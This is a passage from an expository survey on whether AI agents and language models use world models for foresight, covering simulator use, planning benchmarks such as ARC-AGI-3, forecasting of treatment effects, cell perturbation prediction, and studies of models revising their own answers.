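In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) eliminated prediction error by giving agents an exact copy of the environment to use as a simulator. Before any real move, an agent could try an action in the copy and see its exact effects.

The nine agents were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate photorealistic rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. The simulator was hidden from the agents in one condition and optional in another. The rate of use is the share of tasks in which an agent called the simulator at least once.

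| Model | Success, simulator hidden | Success, simulator optional | Rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

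Six of the nine models did worse with access to perfect foresight. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points. Each model appears to have attempted 684 tasks, judging by the rates of use, so gains this small could easily be chance. Maverick's eight-point fall was probably too large to be chance. GPT-5's improvement came from the two puzzle games, where it solved about 13 more puzzles out of 128. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban.

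In a third condition, Qian and colleagues instructed the agents to simulate before every real action. Average success fell further on all four kinds of task. This may be partly because, in the procedure they describe, each simulated action uses up one of the agent's limited steps, leaving fewer real moves to reach the goal.

Many agents kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. Others misread the simulated outcome or stuck to their original idea regardless. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misused predictions at about 15%. They also found that agents succeeded less often on tasks where they called the simulator more. This is weak evidence that using the simulator hurts performance, because agents may call it more when a task is hard.

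The researchers ran a similar test with questions about pictures, in which agents could ask a video generator called Wan2.1 to draw a scene. Six of the nine models used it for about 1% of questions or fewer, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy changed by at most one point. When agents used the generator, they usually wanted to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator could draw a plausible picture of it and reinforce the error.

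These agents had to decide when to simulate, what to try and how to read the result. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a fixed procedure handled all of that by simulating every proposal and comparing the scores. This difference probably explains why imperfect predictions helped a 4-billion-parameter model while perfect predictions hindered much larger models. The larger models are also old now. GPT-6 Astra made good use of forecasts in the block-pushing experiment described earlier, although there too the system supplied a forecast for each plan.

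### Training agents on predicted outcomes

Agents can also learn when to simulate. In *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent chooses at every step how many steps to look ahead, from none up to a fixed limit. The policy and a text world model then produce a rollout of that length, which the agent reads before choosing its real action.

Recordings of experts do not show how far ahead the experts looked, so the researchers had to construct this part of the training data. They picked the length that best explained what the expert did next:

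$$K = \arg\max_{k}\left[\log p(a^{*} \mid s, \hat{\tau}_k) - \lambda k\right]$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the expert's action in state $s$, $\hat{\tau}_k$ is a rollout of $k$ steps, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each imagined step. If no rollout makes the expert's action more probable, the best length is zero. After learning from these labels, the agent practised in the real environment, with a reward for success and the same kind of penalty for imagined steps.

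| Agent built on Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, new tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no look-ahead | 19% | 9% | 19% |
| Prompted, with look-ahead | 41% | 20% | 25% |
| Trained to imitate experts | 71% | 50% | 52% |
| Trained with Imagine-then-Plan | 89% | 57% | 68% |

The comparison between the two prompted agents is cleaner because neither was trained to use predictions. The trained agent's 18-point gain over imitation in ALFWorld has more than one cause. Without the final stage of practice, its success rate fell to 71%, the same as imitation alone. Practice with rewards can improve even an agent that doesn't predict what its actions will do, so the 18-point gain does not measure the value of looking ahead.

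In ALFWorld, success peaked when the model imagined three steps ahead, then declined with longer rollouts as errors accumulated. Choosing the rollout length for each situation gave higher success with less computation than using any fixed length or a random one.

Gao and colleagues went further and used simulation only during training. Their method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. When an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, PPO has to work out which of its steps deserved the credit, and it learns nothing directly about actions the agent did not take. WM-PPO estimates the value of those actions from

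$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s, a\right]$$

where $V(s')$ is the chance that the current policy will succeed from the next state $s'$. The world model predicts $s'$ and the critic supplies $V$. At each step the policy samples four actions and carries out one. Training then makes the action with the highest estimated value more likely and the others less likely.

Since the critic is often wrong, the method compares its preferences with actual results. For every training task, the agent plays one full episode, then returns to three random points in it and tries a different action at each where it can. If the actions that the critic strongly preferred have recently led to better results, its strong preferences get more weight in training. Otherwise, the weight falls to zero.

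One ScienceWorld task asks the agent to focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Air qualifies, and focusing on it does not end the game, but the agent cannot put it in the box. Critics from three training runs estimated a 3% to 34% chance of success after the agent focused on air, and a 54% to 80% chance after it walked into the hallway to look for something else. When the agent actually played on, it succeeded in none of 24 attempts after focusing on air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

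| Training method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar number of real steps | 63.5% | 39.3% |
| PPO, more real steps than WM-PPO | 83.1% | 43.8% |
| Estimates action values directly, no predicted outcomes | 84.4% | 46.1% |
| Uses predicted outcomes to train the policy only | 88.4% | 47.2% |
| WM-PPO, which also uses them to train the critic | 87.5% | 52.9% |

The gains over ordinary PPO are large, but the direct method in the third row, which predicts no observations, scored close to the method in the fourth. The two differ only in how they value actions, and the gaps between them, 4 points and 1 point, are smaller than the variation between the direct method's training runs. Predicted outcomes have a clearer advantage in ScienceWorld when they are also used to train the critic. WM-PPO needed 2.7 to 3.8 times as much processor time as PPO for a similar number of real steps.

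After training, the policy acts alone, as Dreamer's does, so it may avoid putting a dirty plate away without predicting anything at that moment.

### Recalling a plan or working one out

A language model might produce a good plan without working out the consequences of any action. Its training text contains many plans, and it may recall one that fits a familiar problem. Researchers who doubted that language models could plan built a benchmark called PlanBench, partly to test whether models were relying on recall. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks.

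Mystery Blocksworld is a test that keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the words with meaningless or misleading ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) lists 20 sets of substitute names, one of which renames the four actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the purpose is to find out whether models rely on common-sense knowledge and how much worse they perform without it. The renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the rules.

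Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with none, some or all of the action and property names replaced. It solved 27 problems with the normal names and 16 with all of them replaced. It always attempted a plan, and the extra failures came from malformed or impossible moves. Since the problems were otherwise identical, the normal names had helped the model.

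Newer models depend much less on the words. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems of eight kinds. Its Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 moves, while PlanBench's have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 moves. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

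| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's results fit the recall argument, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solutions without meaningful names and still nearly matched the planning program. Recognising the problems from their structure cannot account for most of this success. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight kinds of problem this way, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but it lost 7 solutions among those kinds (from 104 to 97) and also 7 among the other four (from 141 to 134).

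However, these problems require less foresight than they might seem to. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any arrangement, so the model has to track where the blocks are but doesn't have to compare the outcomes of different moves. The prompt also stated every rule, and working out consequences from stated rules is easier than predicting them when the rules aren't written down.

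### Games whose rules the agent must discover

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, places an agent in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to find out what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how far the agent gets and how many actions it needs. Human testers could solve all the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the best score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose within months.

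| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| Middle of the year | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| Middle of the year | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The mid-year figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI produced the GPT-5.6 Sol figure with its own settings. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

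The two setups differ in what the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model in the standard setup carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in the adapted setup, so much of its trouble in the standard setup was in retaining what it had learned. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% in the standard one.

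These results are hard to explain by recall, because the games were new. Blind trial and error is also unlikely, because an agent that tested every idea by acting on it would have needed far more actions than Astra used. In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also published some of Astra's notes from the games, which record the positions of objects, the rules Astra had inferred, and ordered plans, such as extending one mechanism to a certain length before shortening another. In the maze game, where Astra could run code, it simulated the patrols explicitly. Its programs predicted their movements, and it compared the predictions with what happened.

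However, the benchmark grades only moves, so a high score does not measure how often Astra simulated a move, how far ahead it looked or how accurate its predictions were. The maze game shows that Astra can build a working simulator when it has an environment to run one in, but it does not show that Astra simulates moves internally in the other setups.

The games are also deterministic, with fixed goals. Once an agent learns what a lever does, the lever does the same thing every time. An agent can therefore master such a game without estimating probabilities, whereas the decision to delete or archive the folder depended entirely on such an estimate.

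## Forecasting the effects of interventions on people and cells

People and cells are less regular than the games just described. A letter urging vaccination persuades some readers and not others, and a drug affects some cells more than others. A planner choosing between such interventions needs to know how much each one changes the average outcome.

That change is the *treatment effect*. Let $Y$ be 1 for a person who gets vaccinated and 0 for a person who does not. In the notation for interventions from the first section, the effect of the letter is

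$$\tau = E[Y \mid do(\text{letter})] - E[Y \mid do(\text{no letter})]$$

Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention, such as a letter about vaccination, with a randomised trial. They randomly assign people to groups called *arms*, send the letter to only one arm, and compare vaccination rates. If 35% of the people who got the letter are vaccinated and 30% of the others are, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points.

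### Two ways to forecast an effect

A language model can forecast the result of a trial by simulating its participants. The forecaster gives the model a description of a person, with or without the intervention (such as a letter), and the model predicts what that person would do. After many predictions for each arm, the forecaster estimates the effect by subtracting the control arm's average from the treatment arm's. Alternatively, the forecaster can give the model the trial's plan and ask it to predict the effect directly.

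When a simulation compares two arms, errors that are the same in both cancel out, but a small error in only one can reverse the result. The following numbers are made up.

| | No letter | Letter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trial | 30% | 35% | +5 points |
| Simulation A | 60% | 65% | +5 points |
| Simulation B | 31% | 30% | −1 point |

Simulation A gets the effect of the letter exactly right, although it would be very unreliable for deciding how many doses to order. Simulation B resembles the real population much more closely, but a planner who trusted it would drop the letter even though it works.

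### Simulated participants

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and three colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments, which measured 469 effects in almost 120,000 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones, and GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall cannot explain it. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions in one large trial, but they were still similar to those for experts' pooled forecasts.

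Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This error does not affect the correlation, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. The exaggeration does no harm when a planner only has to rank equally expensive letters. But if a letter must raise vaccination by more than 3 points to be worth its cost, a planner who relied on a forecast of 4 would wrongly send a letter with a true effect of 2. Halving every forecast would solve the problem if GPT-4 exaggerated the effects of new interventions by the same factor, but a planner cannot assume that. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone.

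Simulations of groups show a similar pattern. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play people discussing a foreign-policy decision, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated effects matched the direction of the human ones in five of six comparisons, but matched their size less reliably. The human experiments date from 2022, so their results may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

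One way to check a simulation without running a trial is to ask whether its participants respond like real people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tested whether this check works. Li and Ji used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions, and simulated every participant with three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

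The models' predictions of individual responses, on a scale from 0 to 100, were off by 24 to 26 points on average. Simple regressions did only slightly better, at 23 to 24 points. But the models' predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, errors in predicting individual responses were almost unrelated to errors in predicting treatment effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

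Li and Ji then chose a prompt by its accuracy in the control group, as a practitioner without trial results would have to. The chosen prompt, which showed the model examples of similar respondents, improved all three models' predictions of individuals but made their estimates of the effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's forecasts of climate-friendly action, the error in the estimated effect rose from 8 to 44 points. A prompt that had the models reason from people's values to their actions gave the most accurate estimates of the effects, but choosing by control-group accuracy would not consistently have selected it.

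Forecasts of behaviour were the least accurate. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 when the reasoning prompt was used. The model apparently overestimated how much persuading people changes what they do. Stronger models may be more accurate, but testing this would require comparing their predicted effects with measured ones, because a realistic simulated control group doesn't show whether a model can predict what the intervention does.

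### Forecasts from study plans

Economists often register a detailed plan before they run a trial. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave such plans to language models and asked them directly to predict the trials' effects. Claude Opus 5 wrote the questions from the plans and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, without access to the results. Of 14,103 questions, 1,459 from 36 papers remained after later steps, which required the paper to report a matching result that could be expressed in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

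The newest sample has 862 questions from 21 papers, all released in May 2026 or later, after GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD. The table gives mean squared errors, which give large errors more weight. One benchmark always predicts no effect, and the other predicts the average effect in the remaining papers.

| Forecast | Each paper counts equally | Same, minus sampling noise | Each question counts equally |
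|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 | 0.0177 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 | 0.0244 |
| Mean of the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 | 0.0254 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 | 0.0255 |

The middle column corrects for the fact that a trial only estimates the true effect. If $f$ is the forecast, $\tau$ the true effect, and $\hat\tau$ the trial's estimate with standard error $SE$, then on average

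$$(f-\hat\tau)^2 = (f-\tau)^2 + SE^2$$

Even a perfect forecast would therefore appear to have some error, so Vivalt subtracts the second term where the papers provide it (538 questions from 19 papers). After this correction, Astra's error is 55% below that of the better benchmark, compared with 39% before. When each question counts equally, so that papers with many questions carry more weight, Astra's uncorrected advantage is 36% and GPT-5.1 has hardly any advantage. The evidence that these models beat simple rules is therefore solid for Astra and weaker for the oldest model. The benchmarks are also easy to beat because neither uses any information about the intervention, and an expert who had read the plan would be harder to beat.

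The models could have forecast well because results had leaked into their training data. Vivalt therefore kept only papers whose results first became public after the model's cutoff, searched talks, abstracts, companion papers and news for earlier disclosures, and excluded any paper with even one disclosed outcome. The models had no web access and were required to report any result they recognised. They reported none from the remaining papers but some from papers the search had already excluded, which suggests that asking them can detect leaks. Vivalt also removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, as if each had leaked, and the models still beat the benchmark with almost half the papers gone. These checks do not rule out the possibility that a researcher revised the plan after seeing some results.

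The models also gave ranges meant to contain the reported result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, but GPT-5.1's ranges contained it only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a planner can use the width to decide which forecasts to check with a trial.

Astra's forecasts were much less exaggerated than GPT-4's. Each increase of 1 SD in its forecasts went with an increase of 0.86 SD in the reported effects. But the sample favours detailed plans and results that closely matched those plans, and forecasts tended to be better for longer plans. The effects of an intervention described in two sentences may be much harder to forecast.

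### Two vaccination trials

An experimenter cannot tell from an average over many trials whether to trust a forecast for one trial. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) examined two field experiments on COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana, both of which used official vaccination records. They simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open models. They also trained the open models further, either on a *corpus* of eight vaccination experiments and six surveys or on a *pilot*, a fifth of the trial being simulated.

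In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised the vaccination rate by 4.7 percentage points among the participants held out for testing. The table shows the effect each open model predicted, in percentage points.

| Model | As released | After the corpus | After the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | 45.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 20.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | −5.0 | 2.8 |

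Training on related studies made the forecasts more erratic. In three of the four models, the wording of the treatment accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in the predictions, although it accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. The training corpus recorded actual behaviour for only two cash incentives, and a labelling error in one of them made cash look harmful.

With the pilot data, the models produced sensible-looking forecasts mostly by copying the pilot's results, including its errors. The pilot's estimate of the payment's effect was 2.6 points, which was too low by chance. In Ghana, where whole villages received the same treatment, each arm of the pilot had only 10 or 11 villages, and its estimates were far off. A large cash payment seemed to lower vaccination by 6.9 points when it actually raised it by 11.2. The models learned the names of the pilot villages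 with high vaccination rates but applied little of this to other villages.

Without extra training, GPT-4o forecast an effect of 4.2 points for the Swedish payment, and Qwen3 32B came within about 2 points of all three effects in Ghana. Both models were trained after the trials were published, so Batistoni and colleagues cannot rule out that the models recalled the results. Exposure to a trial does not guarantee recall, though, since OLMo 2's forecasts were poor despite the Swedish trial being in its training data.

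### Why predicting individuals well is not enough

The pilot-tuned models did predict individual Swedes fairly well. Their squared error was 15% to 17% lower than that of a forecast giving everyone in an arm the same probability. The models learned to do this from people's answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines, and a simple regression on those answers predicted equally well.

These models could still miss the payment's effect because the effect hardly matters for this score. For a person who gets vaccinated with probability $p$, a forecast of $q$ has an expected squared error of

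$$E[(q-Y)^2] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

In the earlier example, a letter raises vaccination from 30% to 35%. A model that ignores the letter predicts 30% in both arms. Its error in the treated arm is 0.2275 + 0.05² = 0.2300, so ignoring the effect adds 0.0025, or about 1%. Averaged across two equal arms, the increase is half that. Learning who has favourable attitudes, as the Swedish models did, would reduce the error by about 0.036, some 15 times the increase in the treated arm. Training that rewards individual accuracy therefore strongly rewards learning who gets vaccinated but gives almost no reward for learning what the letter does.

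### How much the studies conflict

Vivalt's results look far better than those of Batistoni and colleagues, but the two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the results. Vivalt used frontier models from 2025 and 2026 and let them reason at length about a full study plan. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and had them predict one participant at a time. The vaccination trials measured a single, officially recorded behaviour, while Vivalt's questions cover many outcomes and populations. Neither study tested its models with the other's method, so it is unclear how much of the gap in results comes from the models.

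The gap also shrinks when the errors are converted to the same units. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate between 20% and 80%, one standard deviation is 40 to 50 percentage points. Astra's mean absolute error of 0.098 SD is therefore 4 or 5 points, which is roughly the size of the Swedish payment's effect. A forecaster could comfortably beat simple rules over 862 questions and still easily fail to predict whether this payment works.

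The vaccination trials also could not have been used to identify a good forecaster. Even a perfect forecast can have a typical error of up to 3.5 points across the five treatments because of chance variation among the held-out Swedes. Predicting no effect gave an error of 2.3 points, and the pilot-tuned models had errors of 2.3 to 3.0. These results are strong evidence against the corpus-tuned models, whose errors were 8 to 19 points, but much weaker evidence about the rest.

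If a planner has fifty possible campaigns and money to test five, forecasts like Astra's seem good enough to help choose which five to test. But they are not accurate enough to replace the tests when a difference of a few points would change the decision.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists face the same problem on a larger scale. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form some 200 million pairs, far too many to test. In a *perturbation* experiment, researchers silence or activate a gene and then measure the *expression* of thousands of genes, or how actively the cell uses each one. A model that predicts the result without the experiment is a world model whose state is a list of expression levels and whose action is the choice of gene.

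The effect of perturbation $p$ is the difference between the average expression in treated cells and in untreated *control* cells:

$$\delta_p = x_p - x_{\text{control}}$$

Most genes barely react to a typical perturbation, so a model can predict $x_p$ almost perfectly by copying the control cells. *The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) measured how misleading this can be by testing GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes, on 509 perturbations it had not seen. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.977 for expression but 0.076 for changes in expression. Predicting the same average change for every perturbation did better on changes, at 0.267.

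Training caused part of the problem. When Gao also trained GEARS to predict the changes accurately, the correlation rose to 0.179, and to about 0.22 with a correction based on similar perturbations. Both figures are still below the trivial baseline. Gao reports better results after transferring the retrained network to a second dataset, supposedly from a different cell line. But *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) describes that dataset as coming from K562 cells, the same line used to train the network. The result therefore probably shows transfer to a different experiment rather than to a different kind of cell.

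### Whether deep networks beat simple baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues started much of this debate. They tested seven deep-learning models, five of them *foundation models* trained on measurements from large numbers of cells. One task was to predict what happens when researchers activate two genes at once, given the results for each gene alone and for some other pairs. They compared the models with a baseline that adds the two separate changes. If activating gene A raises the expression of a third gene by 2 units and activating gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 for both together.

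Every deep model had a larger error than this sum. By definition, the sum cannot predict *interactions*, where the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Predicting interactions is the main reason to want a more complex model, but none of the seven models identified them better than a baseline that always predicted no change from the control cells.

In a second task, the models had to predict the effects of silencing genes that had not been silenced in the training data. None consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training results. The best method was a linear model trained on perturbations in another cell line. Pretraining on ordinary cells helped little. That fits the distinction between observation and intervention, because data from undisturbed cells show which genes are active together but not which would respond if one of them were silenced.

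*Systema*, another 2025 benchmark, also found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods across ten datasets. A 2025 preprint, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, disputed this conclusion, attributing it to flawed scoring. Poor scoring can hide skill as well as exaggerate it, and the 2026 benchmarks suggest that both sides are partly right.

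*OCCAM* (2026) presents a network that was better than eight other methods, including four simple baselines, at making predictions that distinguish one perturbation from another. This is progress, because predicting the same average for every perturbation cannot distinguish them. But the network led in only 5 of 12 comparisons once the baselines were included. In one stem cell line, the five deep models had errors in expression levels at least ten times as large as those from using the control cells' levels as the prediction.

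*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including three baselines, and found no consistent advantage for the complex ones. The results also show that a model's predicted changes can correlate closely with the real ones and still be of little use for finding the most affected genes. In one test on cells from new donors, every model's predicted changes had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones, but its list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true list by only about 35%.

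Models can also predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong, or the reverse. For unfamiliar drugs, two models predicted correctly whether a gene's expression would rise or fall about 81% of the time, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the real size. A third model got the overall size about right but the direction right in only 49% of cases, no better than chance. GPT-4 overestimated the size of effects on people.

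Other work from 2026 suggests that better information can improve predictions. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that a model using language-derived descriptions of gene function did best on the genes that responded in one dataset, although every model performed poorly on a genome-wide one. Sharma and Zelezniak (2026), in *How Far Can Linear Go?*, improved the linear approach. Silencing different genes often triggers a common stress response, so their method describes each perturbation by a short list of numbers shared across cell lines and learns how strongly a new line reacts to each. It outperformed existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge, and one version needs only ten measured perturbations from the new line.

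### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest in perturbation prediction. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), the 2025 contest covered 300 perturbations in one line of stem cells, with half of them available for training, and attracted more than 1,200 teams. Some teams exploited flaws in the scoring, and one leading entry was named "Leaderboard Hacker". In *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, a participant, nathanlapierre731428, reports finishing 38th with a simple regression on averaged cells.

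The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effects of silencing 300 genes in cell lines for which they received only untreated examples. The new scoring gives 0 for predicting the average response to all 300 perturbations and 1 for matching a repeat of the real experiment. The median score on the validation leaderboard was 0.071, so half the teams did little or no better than predicting the average response.

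In *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) entered a model that AI agents had developed under human direction. It scored 0.234 on the validation lines, ranking 123rd of 1,458 teams, and 0.220 on three further lines in the final test. The small drop suggests that the model had not merely adapted to the validation lines. Early versions averaged the responses of related cells from public data, giving more weight to the most similar lines. The largest single improvement, from 0.134 to 0.179, came when the agents began to predict the size of each response separately from its direction.

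## Checking and revising one's own answers

Reflection, unlike forecasting, comes after an action. The simplest thing for a language model to reflect on is an answer it has just written. It can reread the answer, look for faults and write a new version. This is *self-revision*, which many papers call self-correction. A model can revise alone or with *external feedback*, which is information about the answer from outside the model, such as a test result.

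### Answer, critique, revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built an early version of the loop from a single model.

1. The model answers the request.
2. The same model reads its answer and criticises it, guided by examples of specific, usable criticism.
3. It reads the request, the answer and the criticism, and writes a revision.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to four times, or stops when it finds nothing more to improve.

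For example, a first program might add the numbers from 1 to $n$ one at a time. The criticism is that this is slow and that a formula exists, so the revised program computes $n(n+1)/2$.

GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks by revising their own answers. Much of this gain came from tasks where quality is a matter of taste. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones by 75% to 25%, which is counted as a 49-point gain in the average. On school maths problems, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT checked its own maths answers, its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

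Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, disputed that models could correct their own reasoning. They let GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise their answers up to twice under two conditions. In one, the model worked alone. In the other, the researchers stopped the revisions as soon as the model reached the correct answer, as some earlier studies had done.

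| Model and test | First answer | Revising alone | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Both models got worse on both tests when working alone. The gains in the last column are weak evidence of skill, because a model that keeps its right answers and retries its wrong ones can only improve. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing among the untried options would fix half of the errors in two rounds, raising GPT-3.5 to 88% and GPT-4 to 91%. GPT-3.5 did slightly better than this, and GPT-4 did worse.

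How much revision lowered scores depended partly on how the researchers asked for it. When they told GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its maths score fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds. They also found that a vague first request had inflated one of the gains in *Self-Refine*. ChatGPT had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised the share it included from 44% to 67%. When the first request stated the full requirement, ChatGPT included 82% of the words on its first attempt, and revision lowered this to 75%.

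Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. When copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers to the school maths problems, they reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

### The same second pass for people and models

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models. Each answered a question, then saw it again with the earlier answer and could keep or change that answer. The three tasks were judging a reviewer's score out of ten from a film review, matching an answer to a maths question with the reasoning behind it, and working out the order of events in a text.

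The five main models are old, with four dating from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Each task also had 10 to 15 human participants, all non-experts. The table shows first- and second-pass results, measured by squared error for the ratings (lower is better) and by accuracy for the rest.

| Who revised | Film ratings | Maths reasoning | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
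| People, best three | 1.60 → 1.21 | 90.1% → 92.0% | 49.0% → 51.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |

People improved on all three tasks. Every model got worse at the film ratings and hardly changed on the other two. Tao and colleagues then ran the tasks ten times, comparing revised answers with fresh answers that the models wrote without seeing their first attempt. On the maths and event tasks, revised answers were mostly no better or worse than fresh ones. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose revised answers were slightly worse on maths and slightly better on the order of events (54.8% against 53.0%).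 Tao and colleagues overlook the second result when they write that no model gained significantly.

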